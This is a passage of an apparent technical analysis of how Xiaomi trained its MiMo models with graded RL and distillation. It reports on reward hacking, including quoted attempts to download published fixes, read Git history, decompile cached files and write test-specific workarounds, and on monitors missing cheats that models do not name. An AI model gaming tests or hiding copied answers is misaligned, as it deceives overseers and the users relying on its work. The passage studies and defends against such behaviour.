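$$A_i' = \lambda f_i A_i , \qquad \lambda = \frac{\sum_{j \in P} A_j}{\sum_{j \in P} f_j A_j} .$$

Failed attempts keep their original advantages. The total advantage of the passing attempts always stays the same, because their new values add up to λ times the denominator of λ, which equals the original sum.

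In the Astropy group, the five passes hold 5 × 0.6875 = 3.4375 units of advantage. The repairs in this table are invented for illustration, but the factors follow the published rules:

| Passing attempt | Tier | Factor | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-line correction | Top, first | 1 | 0.6875 | 1.026 |
| Same correction, slightly inconsistent style | Top, second | 0.9 | 0.6875 | 0.924 |
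| Correction with a redundant helper function | Middle, first | 0.85 | 0.6875 | 0.872 |
| Special cases scattered over three files | Middle, last | 0.4 | 0.6875 | 0.410 |
| Unrequested rewrite of the class | Bottom | 0.2 | 0.6875 | 0.205 |
| Total | | 3.35 | 3.4375 | 3.4375 |

The discounts reduce the total positive advantage to 0.6875 × 3.35, or about 2.30, and multiplying by λ = 1.49 restores the original total. The two-line correction now counts five times as much as the rewrite, but both have a positive advantage, so training still reinforces the rewrite. The advantage of each of the 11 failures stays at −0.3125.

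The five passes earn five points in total under both methods. Plain GRPO gives each pass one point, while GAR gives them roughly 1.34, 1.24, 1.18, 0.72 and 0.52. Subtracting the group mean of 0.3125 from these rewards gives the advantages in the table.

The training software departs from this rule by capping λ at 1.5, since a very large multiplier could make a single attempt dominate. The group above falls just inside the limit. When the cap applies, the software subtracts the group's new mean so that the advantages still sum to zero, but the total credit for passing is no longer the same.

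As a useful side effect, the limit makes the model learn less from a group whose only passing attempt is a bad one. Suppose only one attempt in 16 passes, and it is a sprawling rewrite from the bottom tier. Without the limit, the formula would use λ = 5 because there is no other pass to compare it with, and the attempt would get back its full advantage of 0.9375. With the limit, it gets about 0.32, and each failure moves from −0.0625 to about −0.02.

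A separate rule penalises length. In groups with a high enough pass rate, the software takes a chosen percentile of the passing attempts' lengths as a reference, $\ell^\star$. A passing attempt of length $\ell_i$, counting only the tokens the model generated, then gets the reward

$$\tilde{R}_i = 1 - X\left[\operatorname{clip}\left(\frac{\ell_i/\ell^\star - 1 - \delta}{s - \delta},\ 0,\ 1\right)\right]^{\gamma} .$$

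Here *X* is the largest possible deduction, δ is the excess length allowed without a deduction, *s* is the excess at which the deduction reaches its maximum, and γ controls how sharply the deduction grows. "Clip" keeps the fraction between 0 and 1. With invented values of *X* = 0.2, δ = 0.1, *s* = 1 and γ = 1, an attempt 55 per cent longer than the reference would lose 0.1. Hard tasks are exempt, so the model is free to explore them at length. On other tasks, GAR starts from the adjusted rewards, so a clean but long attempt can get less credit than a clumsier, shorter one.

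### Training with and without the grader

The main experiment trained Flash on programming tasks alone, starting from its state before RL. One run used only test results, and the other added GAR. Both used 128 tasks per step with 16 attempts at each. That makes 2,048 attempts per step, about a twelfth of the batch in the full runs. The team tested both at intervals on DeepSWE and on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of difficult changes to existing projects, with three attempts per task.

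The run without the grader reached 58.5 per cent on DeepSWE at step 20, then fell to 50.2 per cent by step 28, when the team stopped it. Its attempts had grown so long that more and more of them hit the length limit before finishing. The run with the grader scored 62.2 per cent at step 28.

That 12-point lead depends heavily on which training steps are compared. A developer who saw the ungraded run decline would keep its model from step 20, and the graded run's best score, 63.4 per cent, is about 5 points higher than that model's. The graded run has a similar advantage on SWE-bench Pro, where the ungraded run did not collapse. The ungraded run stayed at about 59 per cent from step 16 to step 28, and the graded run reached 62.5 per cent at step 52.

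With the grader, the pass rate on DeepSWE peaked at step 44. 新智元 reports that the pass rate was still rising at step 52, which may be true of SWE-bench Pro. DeepSWE gained only 1.2 points between steps 28 and 44, so the more important result is that the graded run could continue at all.

The graded model also used fewer turns and tokens to solve the same tasks. At step 28, it averaged 16 per cent fewer turns and 10 per cent fewer tokens on DeepSWE. On SWE-bench Pro, it used 54.6 turns instead of 58.4, and 68,600 tokens instead of 79,900.

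According to the abstract of *MiMo-V2.6*, the grader steers the model "towards shorter, more token-efficient solutions". This is true only relative to the ungraded run, because even with GAR, the average training attempt grew from 46,500 tokens at step 1 to 69,900 at step 30.

The experiment may also overstate what GAR contributed to the full runs. It weighted every token equally, whereas the full runs averaged within each task first, which Xiaomi says keeps length from growing too fast. The full runs also had the length penalty, which the experiment's baseline presumably lacked because its reward was plain pass-or-fail. A full run without the grader might therefore have avoided some of the runaway growth in length that ended the ungraded run. The papers also appear to report only one run of each kind, so it is unclear how often ungraded training would collapse.

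### Does the total have to stay the same?

Dong and colleagues also trained Flash with the discount factors but without returning the lost credit. In the Astropy group, that would leave 2.30 units of reinforcement against 3.44 units of discouragement. Too much discouragement can make a model's output more random. Xiaomi also guarded against this when it penalised malformed tool calls.

The measurements show this effect. Entropy rose from 0.36 to 0.91 over 30 steps, compared with 0.51 for the full method, and the average training attempt grew from 47,100 to 114,100 tokens. On DeepSWE, the pass rate fell from 56.5 to 48.8 per cent between steps 18 and 20, then partly recovered. At step 28 the three runs compared as follows:

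| Training of Flash | DeepSWE pass rate | Turns | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test results only | 50.2% | 132 | 191,900 |
| Grader, lost credit not returned | 56.2% | 144 | 236,000 |
| Grader, credit redistributed | 62.2% | 112 | 172,900 |

The model in the middle row had the same quality judgements to learn from, yet it produced the longest attempts of the three. Its pass rate was higher than the ungraded run's, but both runs were unstable by then, so the difference is weak evidence. In these runs, rewarding tidy work led to shorter attempts only when the balance was also right.

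The comparison doesn't show that GAR's way of keeping the balance is the best. A simpler method would use the factors directly as rewards and subtract their mean, much as GRS does with its scores. In the Astropy group, the five passes would then get +0.79, +0.69, +0.64, +0.19 and −0.01, and each failure would get −0.21. Reinforcement and discouragement would again be equal, but the rewrite would get slightly negative credit and failures would count for less. Dong and colleagues work out the algebra of this simpler method and warn against blaming the instability on reward shaping in general, but they report no run that used the method.

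### Who does the grading, and how well?

The first grader was Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which took an average of about 2,000 seconds per group. Xiaomi replaced it with a checkpoint of its own Pro model, taken after supervised fine-tuning and before RL, which cut the time to about 600 seconds. The same checkpoint graded the attempts of both Pro and Flash.

Dong and colleagues write that the replacement keeps "good accuracy", but they give no figure and don't say what they measured it against. Neither paper reports how often the grader agrees with human reviewers, or with itself when it grades a group twice. Xiaomi checked whether judge models repeated their verdicts on the office tasks. Grading the coding tasks is harder, and a similar check would show how much of the ranking is noise. Maintainers are inconsistent enough that METR had to correct for it, so perfect agreement with people isn't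 a realistic standard.

As the main outside check, Claude Opus 5 audited the results on 30 randomly chosen DeepSWE tasks. For each task, it received up to three unlabelled attempts from each training run, in random order, and scored them on the same five criteria. At step 28, the average score was 4.03 for the graded run and 3.70 for the ungraded one. Among attempts that passed, those from the graded run had an average win rate of 69.8 per cent. The graded run also produced the top-ranked attempt in 65 per cent of the groups.

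The win rate is the most useful of these figures, because the auditor also ranked failures, and the ungraded model was failing more often by that point. Thirty tasks is a small sample, though. Winning 65 per cent of them means about 20 wins, and a fair coin gives 20 or more heads in 30 tosses about 5 per cent of the time. Some of the gap could also reflect the ungraded model's general decline. The largest improvements were in precision, minimal changes and side effects, which one would expect to suffer when a model adds workarounds to pass.

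Because the auditor was a different model, it's less likely that the graded run had merely learned the quirks of Xiaomi's checkpoint. But the auditor applied the same criteria the grader had used in training, so the audit can't show whether those criteria are the right ones. A maintainer might care more about clear names, documentation or new tests. Xiaomi says its goal is code that is ready to merge, and maintainer review, which METR has used, would measure that directly.

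A model that trains against a grader for long enough may learn to get better ranks without doing better work. The coding grader reads the record of the work as well as the code, so an attempt might earn a better rank by justifying its choices persuasively. The criterion of minimal changes could also favour a patch that leaves out something necessary but untested. The grader also stays the same while the model improves, so by the end of Pro's run it was judging work by a considerably stronger version of itself.

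Several features of the design limit the damage. A badly written attempt can't gain anything from the grader unless it first passes the tests. Criticism needs evidence, and the grader can run code instead of trusting an explanation. Language models sometimes prefer text that resembles their own, but here all 16 attempts come from the same model, so such a preference should largely cancel out. If the grader returns an unusable result, for example by omitting a passing attempt, the software keeps the original advantages. Xiaomi tried fake solutions on its office checklists, but neither paper reports a deliberate attempt to fool the coding grader's sense of quality. (The same agent also checks for copied answers and gives them no reward.)

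### Better judgement or more computing?

The comparison matches the two Flash runs by training step, not by cost, so the graded run used more computing. In Pro's full run, the money spent on grading would have paid for about 15 per cent more steps without grading. But the ungraded Flash run was getting worse when it stopped, so extra steps would hardly have helped it as grading helped the other run.

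It is less clear which part of the grader produced the benefit. Dong and colleagues argue that comparing attempts side by side reveals unnecessary complexity that is hard to notice in one attempt alone, and that a grader has to explore the code because a single reading misses too much. Both arguments are reasonable, but the papers test neither. They include no grader that scores attempts one at a time and none that is given only the patches. They also don't try a rule that requires no judgement, such as giving more credit to the passing attempt with the smallest patch. Such a rule would take almost no compute, and if it produced most of the benefit, it would be hard to justify using an agent that needs much more.

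The full runs can't show what effect the grader had, because Xiaomi used it in both and trained no ungraded version for comparison. The small experiment hints at where computing improves results. By its peak at step 44, the experiment's graded Flash run had learned from about 90,000 attempts, all at programming tasks, and scored 63.4 per cent on DeepSWE. The full Flash run used more than 750,000 attempts, roughly two thirds of them at programming tasks, and scored 65.7 per cent at the end of its RL stage.

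## How did Xiaomi try to stop the models from cheating, and did it work?

The quickest way to fix Astropy's misleading error message is to copy the fix that Astropy's developers have already published. In one attempt quoted in *MiMo-V2.6*, the model tried to do this. It reasoned, "Let me just look at the file directly from the GitHub raw URL", and issued a command to download the file. A copied fix passes the tests, so plain GRPO reinforces the download along with everything else in the attempt. This is reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing the intended task.

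### Copied answers and code written for the tests

Xiaomi gives five examples from repair tasks, each from a single attempt:

| Project | Task | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| pytest | Fix the loading of configuration files on Windows | Installed a newer pytest and read its source |
| Astropy | Correct the misleading error message | Downloaded the source file from GitHub |
| Matplotlib | Stop a cleared plot from bringing back hidden labels | Copied the latest version of the whole project |
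| Django | Make a form field check its required parts | Read the change history of the original bug report |
| Sphinx | Remove a wrong return type from class documentation | Listed newer releases, to find one with the fix |

All five routes need network access. Xiaomi doesn't report how often the model took them. Using a published fix does harm in training because the model gets credit for a diagnosis it never made, and most of its users' bugs have no published fix. A programmer at work might reasonably use an existing fix rather than rewrite it.

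The answer can also be inside the container. To check a task's tests, Xiaomi has to run them with the historical fix in place, and building the project in that state leaves traces. Python, for example, stores a compiled copy of the modules it loads. If Xiaomi restores the old source but leaves the compiled copy, the model can decompile that copy and read the fix. Build logs, leftover patch files and saved test output can also reveal the answer.

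In a third kind of cheating, the model writes code that passes the tests without doing the job properly. Xiaomi found examples in models trained without quality grading, including code that swallowed errors or used settings specific to the evaluation. Xiaomi punishes this less than copying. A confirmed copy gets a reward of 0, whereas a passing attempt that uses a workaround aimed at the tests usually drops into the bottom tier of GAR, where it can keep a small positive advantage.

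The team knew about the problem well before V2.6. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report*, published in January, has an appendix titled "Reward Hacking of SWE-Bench".

### Removing the opportunities

Xiaomi first tried to train the model out of cheating by turning cases from early experiments into mid-training examples. In each example, MiMo reflects on its faulty reasoning, rewrites that turn, and continues from the task description. The original mistake stays recognisable in the rewritten reasoning, so the example shows the model how to notice and correct it. Xiaomi reports that this improved the model's alignment but gives no measurement.

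The team then cleaned the environments. It removed build logs, test output, leftover patches and compiled files, and emptied caches that might hold the answer, including those outside the project's folder. Most projects record their history in Git as a series of commits, or saved changes. Xiaomi kept the commits up to the task's starting point and deleted the later ones, along with the labels that pointed to them. It also cut off the container's network access and told the model not to look for existing solutions.

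Cutting off network access is probably the strongest of these measures, because it blocks all five routes in the table, as well as online routes that nobody has thought of. Banning particular commands works less well. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a survey by the American research nonprofit MIRI, reports that when Alibaba's Qwen team blocked certain GitHub actions, agents tried to get around the block with other commands.

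Deleting files removes only the traces that someone thinks to look for. Xiaomi also had to keep the outside software that a project needs to be rebuilt offline, which can include a copy of the target project. Cleaning can't remove a fix that the model memorized in pre-training, which included program code. Copying from memory leaves no command in the record, so a later audit would also struggle to find it.

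Isolation also may not remove the habit of looking for published fixes. Suppose the model tries to download the fix, gets a network error, and then repairs the bug honestly. The attempt passes, so training reinforces the failed download too. The grader may treat the download as a serious fault in how the model worked, but Xiaomi's rule gives zero reward only when the solution depended on an outside or leaked answer. A model trained this way could still try to download the published fix when a user gives it a working connection.

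### An agent that looks for shortcuts

Xiaomi then ran a "hack agent" in the cleaned environments to find exploits the team had missed. The agent started from known tricks, such as recovering the solution from cached files or from a preinstalled copy of the project, and searched for new ones. It found many exploits that the team had not seen during training and that the clean-up did not cover. The team blocked them and ran the agent again, which exposed more, and repeated this process until the agent could find no successful exploit in any environment.

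Having an agent attack the environments repeatedly is a much better test than a checklist, because the agent can find ways to cheat that nobody listed in advance. But the final result depends on how hard the agent tried. Xiaomi plots the share of environments that the agent could exploit after each round, but its written account doesn't include that share, the number of rounds, or the number of tries the agent had at each task.

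The number of screening attempts matters because RL makes many attempts at each task. If an agent finds an obscure shortcut one time in twenty, a single screening attempt would miss it 95 per cent of the time. In training, at least one of 16 independent attempts would find it about 56 per cent of the time. If the task is hard and the cheating attempt is the only one that passes, it gets an advantage of +0.9375, the largest that a pass-or-fail reward allows in a group of 16. Training can then make the agent use the shortcut regularly.

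The cross-checks on the tests, in which an auditing agent compares four attempts with their scores, can expose a different fault, a test so lax that a wrong repair passes. This comparison won't expose copying, because a copied fix is correct and the auditor and the tests will agree. Finding copying requires examining how an attempt reached its answer, so Xiaomi also searched the records of such attempts for shortcuts. If a model takes a shortcut in one of every twenty attempts, a set of four will include one only about 19 per cent of the time. Running the tests eight times doesn't expose copying either, since a leaked answer passes reliably. Xiaomi doesn't report how many cheats or faulty tests these checks found.

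### Catching cheats during the runs

Xiaomi expected some shortcuts to survive, so it kept auditing attempts throughout training and used the results to clean the environments further. The agent that ranks successful repairs first checks them for copied answers, as Dong and colleagues describe. If the agent confirms copying, the software sets that attempt's reward to 0 and recalculates the group.

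In the Astropy example, suppose one of the five passing attempts copied the published fix. Setting its reward to 0 leaves four passes among the 16 attempts and lowers the group's mean reward to 0.25. The copied fix's advantage falls from +0.6875 to −0.25, so training discourages it, and the advantage of each honest pass rises to +0.75 before the quality ranking. If all five passing attempts had copied the fix, every reward would be 0 and the software would drop the group.

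The method also depends on the grader detecting when a model has copied the developer's published fix. Such fixes are usually small, well placed and in the project's own style, which are the qualities the grading criteria reward. An undetected copy could therefore rank first and earn more credit than it would under plain GRPO. When the grader returns an unusable result, the original rewards stand, including any earned by cheating.

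With this check in place, confirmed cheating stayed below 2 per cent of trajectories throughout both the Pro and Flash runs. This upper limit is the only rate Xiaomi has published. If it refers to all trajectories in the batches, there could have been up to about 500 confirmed cheats per step and 15,000 per run.

The share could be higher among tasks where cheating was possible. Programming made up 68 per cent of the tasks, so if all the confirmed cheats were in programming, up to 2.9 per cent of programming attempts cheated. The check covers only passing attempts, so if half of the programming attempts passed, up to nearly 6 per cent of those passes were cheats.

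It also counts only some kinds of cheating. The confirmation rule concerns copied answers, so workarounds aimed at the tests may not be included. Xiaomi describes the zero-reward rule only for tasks graded with GAR and mentions no such rule for GRS, the method it used on some tasks with high pass rates. This could be a problem because a leaked answer makes a task look easy, which could help it qualify for GRS. The behaviour score might still penalise copying on GRS tasks if the scoring guide covers it.

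Xiaomi's count probably leaves out failed attempts to cheat too, and these can be the majority. According to MIRI, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried 18 times to recover the answer key in runs of BrowseComp, a test of web research, and succeeded twice. MIRI also quotes METR's finding that the same model tried to cheat in about 80 per cent of its runs on tasks in an early version of a benchmark called MirrorCode. METR counted attempts to cheat, whereas Xiaomi counted confirmed successes in environments it had spent several rounds cleaning, so Xiaomi's lower figure of 2 per cent doesn't show that MiMo is more honest.

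Still, the trend is encouraging. If cheating earned the model more reward, it would probably spread from step to step, but confirmed cases did not exceed 2 per cent in 30 steps. However, the confirmed rate would also stay flat if the model became better at hiding its copying.

### The leak in the released tasks

In October, the month Xiaomi reportedly released its RL tasks, the evaluation company Vals AI reported that many coding tasks exposed their own answers. Secondhand accounts of its findings differ. CMLKevin and Sun (2026) write in *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety* that two thirds of the environments Xiaomi open-sourced had leaks in their Git logs. Other accounts make the stronger claim that MiMo itself found the answer in the Git history in two thirds of coding tasks.

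The first claim is about the tasks and the second is about the model's behaviour, because an answer can be in the log without the model ever opening it. CMLKevin and Sun's version is evidence of a flaw in the environments, but it doesn't show how often any model used it. They also have a stake in the subject, since they plan to audit training environments for Chinese AI companies and are looking for funding.

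The two-thirds figure probably refers to the roughly 3,000 software-engineering tasks, which would mean that about 2,000 of them have a leak. It probably doesn't refer to all 7,000 released tasks, because two thirds of those would be about 4,700, more than the programming and security tasks combined, and the web-design and office tasks have no historical fix to leak.

The same leak had already turned up in SWE-bench Verified, a well-known benchmark. Its users discovered agents searching the Git history for the future state of the code, according to NIST, the US standards agency. The MiMo tasks with the leak are the ones Xiaomi published for training, so the finding doesn't by itself undermine Pro's or Flash's scores on public benchmarks.

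It is hard to square with Xiaomi's account of the clean-up, though. Xiaomi writes that it deleted later commits for every task and that the hack agent ended up with no way in. There are at least three ways in which both accounts could be true:

1. Xiaomi may have packaged the released tasks separately and missed a step that it applied to the training tasks.
2. The deletion may have been incomplete. Removing a branch or label hides commits from an ordinary search, but Git can keep the underlying data until someone clears it out.
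3. The answer may lie in the past. Xiaomi made some tasks from features that already existed in a program. If the model has to write such a feature again, the commits before the starting point may contain the original.

Only the first would mean that the runs of Pro and Flash were free of the leak. It also seems the most likely, because the Git log is an obvious place to look and Xiaomi's team had known about cheating on SWE-bench since at least January. A hack agent that found obscure cached files should not have missed the leak in two thirds of the tasks. If the leak was in the training environments, the rate of under 2 per cent would mean either that the models rarely looked at the log or that the grader rarely detected it when they did.

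The leak could more easily have affected the results for the small 9B model, because Xiaomi trained it on the released tasks. After coding RL, its score rose by 5.1 points on SWE-bench Verified, 3.0 on SWE-bench Pro and 8.3 on a small in-house benchmark drawn from the same distribution as the training tasks. A larger gain on the in-house benchmark is normal, because models often improve most on tasks like those they trained on. But if that benchmark has the leak too, part of the 8.3 points could come from the model learning to read the log.

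Xiaomi appears not to have replied in public. The October version of *MiMo-V2.6* doesn't mention the finding, but it may have been written earlier. CMLKevin and Sun estimate that the main Chinese AI companies each have only five to ten people working on alignment and reducing harm. They also report, from conversations with staff, that project leaders prefer to have senior researchers work on improving the models. If that is true at Xiaomi, a missed packaging step would be unsurprising, but CMLKevin and Sun don't discuss Xiaomi's staffing specifically.

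### Does cheating spread to other behaviour?

A model that has learned to copy answers from a Git log may do only that, or it may also start to cheat on other tasks or become less trustworthy in general. The evidence for these two broader effects is not equally strong.

Anthropic reported the more worrying outcome in 2025. Models that learned to cheat during RL on coding tasks later misbehaved in unrelated tests, an effect called emergent misalignment. The researchers had first taught a model about possible hacks, such as ending the test program early with the code that signals success. They did this by training it on a mixture of 99 per cent ordinary text and 1 per cent invented documents. They then put it through RL on coding tasks from Anthropic's own production training. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic had trained normally for public use, showed no emergent misalignment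 in the same tests.

In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom repeated the experiment on open models at the UK AI Security Institute. They only partly reproduced the effect. They released their code, along with some of the trained models and recorded attempts.

*Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reports a milder result. The researchers trained two open models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b, on a large set of coding tasks that a model could cheat on. Some tasks came from existing sources such as SWE-bench, and the researchers designed others to make the cheating as varied as possible. Both models learned to cheat reliably and also cheated in environments they had not trained in, but neither showed the serious misbehaviour that Anthropic had seen. Before cheating, GPT-OSS usually wrote something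 like "let's cheat" in its reasoning, while Kimi did not. A monitor that searches for such words would therefore catch GPT-OSS but miss Kimi. MiMo's reasoning in the five quoted cases is closer to Kimi's, because it openly describes what MiMo is about to look up but never calls it cheating.

Published results may also exaggerate the broader effect. A reader commenting on *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* claims that several private attempts to produce this effect through RL failed and went unpublished. One comment is weak evidence, but failures often go unpublished in this kind of research. Another reader suggests that safety training during RL may have protected Kimi.

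This evidence suggests that cheating learned in training can spread to similar tasks, but leads to wider misbehaviour only under some conditions. All three experiments rewarded cheating on purpose, whereas Xiaomi gave no reward for confirmed copying. The few cheats that got through seem unlikely to have made MiMo generally misaligned. It is more plausible that they left it with a lasting tendency to look up answers, which a user could easily miss because the copied repair would work.

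### Tests that the release makes possible

Anyone with the released tasks can open a container, list the commits, and compare them with the reference fix. This doesn't require a GPU, and it would show how many tasks have the leak and which of the three explanations is right. With a closed model, outsiders can build tests that give the model a chance to cheat, but they can't inspect the tasks it trained on.

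Measuring behaviour takes more work: a researcher could run Flash on the leaking tasks and on repaired copies, then compare the pass rates and the commands it runs. NIST describes a similar comparison by the evaluator Scale AI, which caught models looking up benchmark answers online. When Scale AI blocked Hugging Face, where many of the answers were, performance fell by about 15 per cent. Because Flash's weights are public, the researcher could also read all of its reasoning, which providers of closed models often withhold or summarise.

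A team could run a more ambitious experiment with the 9B model by training one copy on the leaking tasks and another on the repaired ones, then testing both in new environments with planted answers. Most studies of whether cheating carries over to new environments use tasks that researchers made easy to cheat on, but this flaw came from a company's real training resources.

A negative result from the 9B model might not apply to Pro or Flash, though. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, which used about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit, found that Qwen models learned to cheat very slowly through RL unless the researchers asked them to look for exploits. After fine-tuning on examples of cheating, the cheating also generalized to new problems much more readily in OpenAI's GPT-OSS models than in Qwen 3 models. Xiaomi built its 9B model on a later Qwen, which might also be less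 prone to cheating. But Xiaomi fine-tuned it on material generated by MiMo, so it could have picked up MiMo's habits.

Outsiders cannot check the rate of under 2 per cent because Xiaomi has released neither the recorded attempts nor the grader's instructions.

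## How were skills trained that no automatic test can check?

RL needs a grader, and a reliable one is hard to build for some agent work. *MiMo-V2.6* gives three examples: long game-development projects, scientific research, and embodied intelligence, which means controlling a robot or a simulated body. A program can confirm that a game starts without crashing, but not that the game is worth playing. A research result may take months to confirm, and a robot's surroundings are hard to simulate and reset thousands of times.

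Xiaomi used RL on some tasks that call for judgement, such as office work and web design. But RL pushes a model towards whatever the grader rewards, so a grader with a consistent fault does more damage the longer the run lasts. After the mixed RL run, the team used other models as teachers for skills where it couldn't design a trustworthy reward. This last round of training is called Multi-Prefix Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation (MOPD2).

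### A score for every token

Distillation trains one model, the student, to behave like another, the teacher. The simplest way is to have the teacher complete many tasks and fine-tune the student on the finished work. The student is then trained only on situations the teacher reached. If it later makes a mistake the teacher would have avoided, it ends up in a situation its training didn't cover and is more likely to make further mistakes. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias.

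In on-policy distillation, the student does the task itself. The teacher writes nothing. It reads the student's attempt and calculates how probable each token would have been if the teacher had been writing at that point. The training software compares this with the student's own probability:

$$A_t = \log \frac{\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t)}{\pi_\theta(y_t)} .$$

Here $y_t$ is the *t*-th token the student wrote, and both probabilities take account of everything before it. $A_t$ does the job of the advantage in GRPO, except that every token gets its own value. Suppose that early in the Astropy repair the student has three possible next moves, each beginning with a different token:

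| Next move | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search the code | 0.5 | 0.8 | +0.47 |
| Edit a file at once | 0.4 | 0.1 | −1.39 |
| Run the tests | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |

If the student edits a file at once, training discourages that choice even if the attempt later passes, whereas plain GRPO would reinforce it.

The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* gives the objective as

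$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t} w_t\, A_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t)\right] ,$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the attempt. The factor $w_t$ corrects for differences between the generating and training software, much as the ratio does in the RL objective, and is zero for tokens on which the two disagree too much. Minimizing $\mathcal{L}$ reduces the reverse KL divergence, a measure of how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's:

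$$D = \sum_{v} \pi_\theta(v) \log \frac{\pi_\theta(v)}{\pi_{\text{teacher}}(v)} .$$

The sum covers every possible next token *v*. In the example, *D* is 0.32. It reaches zero only when the two models' predictions are identical.

Reading an attempt takes far less time than writing one, and Ma and colleagues found almost no delay when they ran the teachers as separate services while the student went on generating. They also tested the older method, fine-tuning the student on the specialists' finished work. That student matched the specialist in instruction following, where a task usually needs one answer. In software engineering, where an attempt could run to 50 turns, it recovered only 65 per cent of the specialist's gain, compared with 95 per cent for on-policy distillation. Exposure bias would produce this pattern, but the software figures come from a single run of the test.

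### What it did for V2-Flash

The clearest before-and-after measurements come from V2-Flash, the first MiMo model trained with the original method, MOPD. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* compares the student with the best available teacher on 12 tests, including these four:

| Test | Student before | Best teacher | Student after |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 89.3 | 93.9, trained by RL | 94.1 |
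| SWE-bench Verified (code repair) | 67.8 | 74.2, trained by RL | 73.4 |
| BrowseComp (web research) | 42.5 | 51.7, trained by fine-tuning | 45.4 |
| Arena-Hard (creative writing) | 90.1 | 90.1, the student itself | 86.2 |

The student caught up with its RL-trained teachers or came close. It recovered only about a third of the fine-tuned teacher's lead on BrowseComp, and it got worse at creative writing, where the best teacher was a copy of itself. (On Arena-Hard's other category, difficult prompts, it improved by 4.1 points with the same kind of teacher.)

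The BrowseComp result matters for V2.6 because Xiaomi uses fine-tuned teachers for the work that has no reliable reward, though one test is weak evidence about fine-tuned teachers in general. *MiMo-V2.6* describes a weakness that could explain the result. Such a teacher has learned from good demonstrations, so it may have seen few of the situations a student reaches after several mistakes, and its probabilities would then be a poor guide.

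### Continuing from recorded work

For V2-Flash and V2.5-Pro, Xiaomi distilled the specialists' skills into a student that had only been fine-tuned. For V2.6, the student had already been through the main RL run, and distillation was meant to add the skills that run couldn't train.

In MOPD2, the student still makes full attempts in domains that have a suitable RL-trained teacher. MOPD2 also adds exercises based on recorded work. Each one gives the student a prefix, which is the complete history of a recording up to one of the model's turns. The student writes only the next turn, and the teacher scores its tokens.

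郑佳美's analysis of *MiMo-V2.6* illustrates the purpose with a task whose crucial decision comes at action 40. To practise that decision in 100 full attempts, the student would have to generate 4,000 actions, and the environment would have to carry out the first 39 of each attempt. If the student has a 2 per cent chance of a serious mistake at each action, it would also reach the decision without one in only about 45 per cent of attempts (0.98³⁹). If it starts from a recording of the first 39 actions instead, it reaches the decision every time and generates only 100 actions in total. The same recording provides 40 starting points, one before each action.

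The saving is smaller if all 40 actions need practice, because the student then generates about as much text as in a full attempt, and the teacher scores every turn in both cases. The technique still saves the time spent running tools, and it lets the student practise all 40 turns at once instead of in order. *Multi-Turn On-Policy Distillation with Prefix Replay* (Liao, Dong and colleagues, 2026), which Xiaomi cites for this technique, reports training at least four times as fast per attempt, with no tool calls. Accuracy was as good as with ordinary on-policy distillation or better. The tasks were mathematics with Python and questions answered with a search tool, which are quite different from building a game.

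Xiaomi takes prefixes from the teachers' own attempts and from the demonstrations used for fine-tuning. The student writes its own next turn rather than copying the one in a demonstration, and the teacher scores what the student wrote.

### Starting from someone else's position

Recorded histories bring back part of the problem that on-policy distillation was supposed to solve. A student that always starts after 39 competent recorded actions gets no practice in recovering from mistakes in its own first 39. As *TurnOPD* (2026) points out, an early action changes what the environment returns later, so the student's own history could soon look quite different from the recording.

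Full attempts have the opposite drawback, since they can lead the teacher into situations it knows little about. *Are Full Rollouts Necessary for On-Policy Distillation?* (2026) deals with this by training on only the first part of each attempt and extending that part as the student improves. Liao and colleagues put both problems into one formula. They prove that at each turn, the gap between the ideal training objective and the one actually used is at most

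$$2B \cdot \mathrm{TV}(d, \rho) + \varepsilon .$$

The first term measures how much the histories used in training, ρ, differ from those the student would reach by itself, *d*. TV is the total variation distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap, and *B* is the largest possible loss. The second term, ε, is the average error from treating the teacher's probabilities as ideal. Training on full attempts makes the first term zero but can make ε large. Training on recordings of the teacher's work keeps ε small, but the first term tends to grow with every turn.

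Liao and colleagues therefore practise early turns more often, reducing the weight by a constant factor at each turn. This suits their tasks but would not suit the 40-action example, where a factor of 0.9 would give action 40 only 0.9³⁹, or 1.6 per cent, of the weight of action 1. *Collect for Coverage, Replay with Evidence* (2026) reports that such a schedule doesn't transfer well to tasks of tens or hundreds of turns. Its alternative is to let the student begin an attempt and the teacher finish it, so that the recordings include positions that result from the student's own actions.

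Xiaomi's coding attempts often exceed 100 turns, so the choice of schedule should matter a good deal, but *MiMo-V2.6* doesn't describe one. For demonstrations, it presents the fixed history as an advantage because the history limits how far the student can stray before the teacher scores it. This is sensible with a fine-tuned teacher, but recovering from early mistakes then depends on what the student learned in RL.

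### Who were the teachers?

For tasks without a reliable check, Xiaomi fine-tuned teachers on "high-quality synthetic demonstrations". It used mixed RL to train teachers for the other tasks. The team decided in advance which teacher would score which material. *MOPD-Router* notes that most systems of this kind also assign teachers by domain.

*MiMo-V2.6* gives few other details about this stage. It names only game development, research and embodied intelligence as examples of the harder domains, without a full list or the share of training each received. It also omits the number of teachers, prefixes and tokens, and doesn't identify the model that wrote the demonstrations. It documents the RL run in far more detail, including its memory failures.

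The origin of the teachers matters because a stronger model can be a worse teacher. Ma and colleagues replaced their mathematics specialist, which came from the same fine-tuned model as the student, with Qwen3-235B-A22B, a much larger and more capable model from Alibaba. The student's average accuracy in mathematics fell from 50.0 to 48.6 per cent, whereas the original specialist had raised it to 58.4. In a variant that compared probabilities over the teacher's 64 most likely tokens, accuracy fell below 1 per cent. At the start, the new teacher's probabilities were almost five times as far from the student's as the original specialist's had been, so training discouraged most of what the student wrote. If Xiaomi's fine-tuned teachers came from the same base as V2.6, they should be less prone to this problem.

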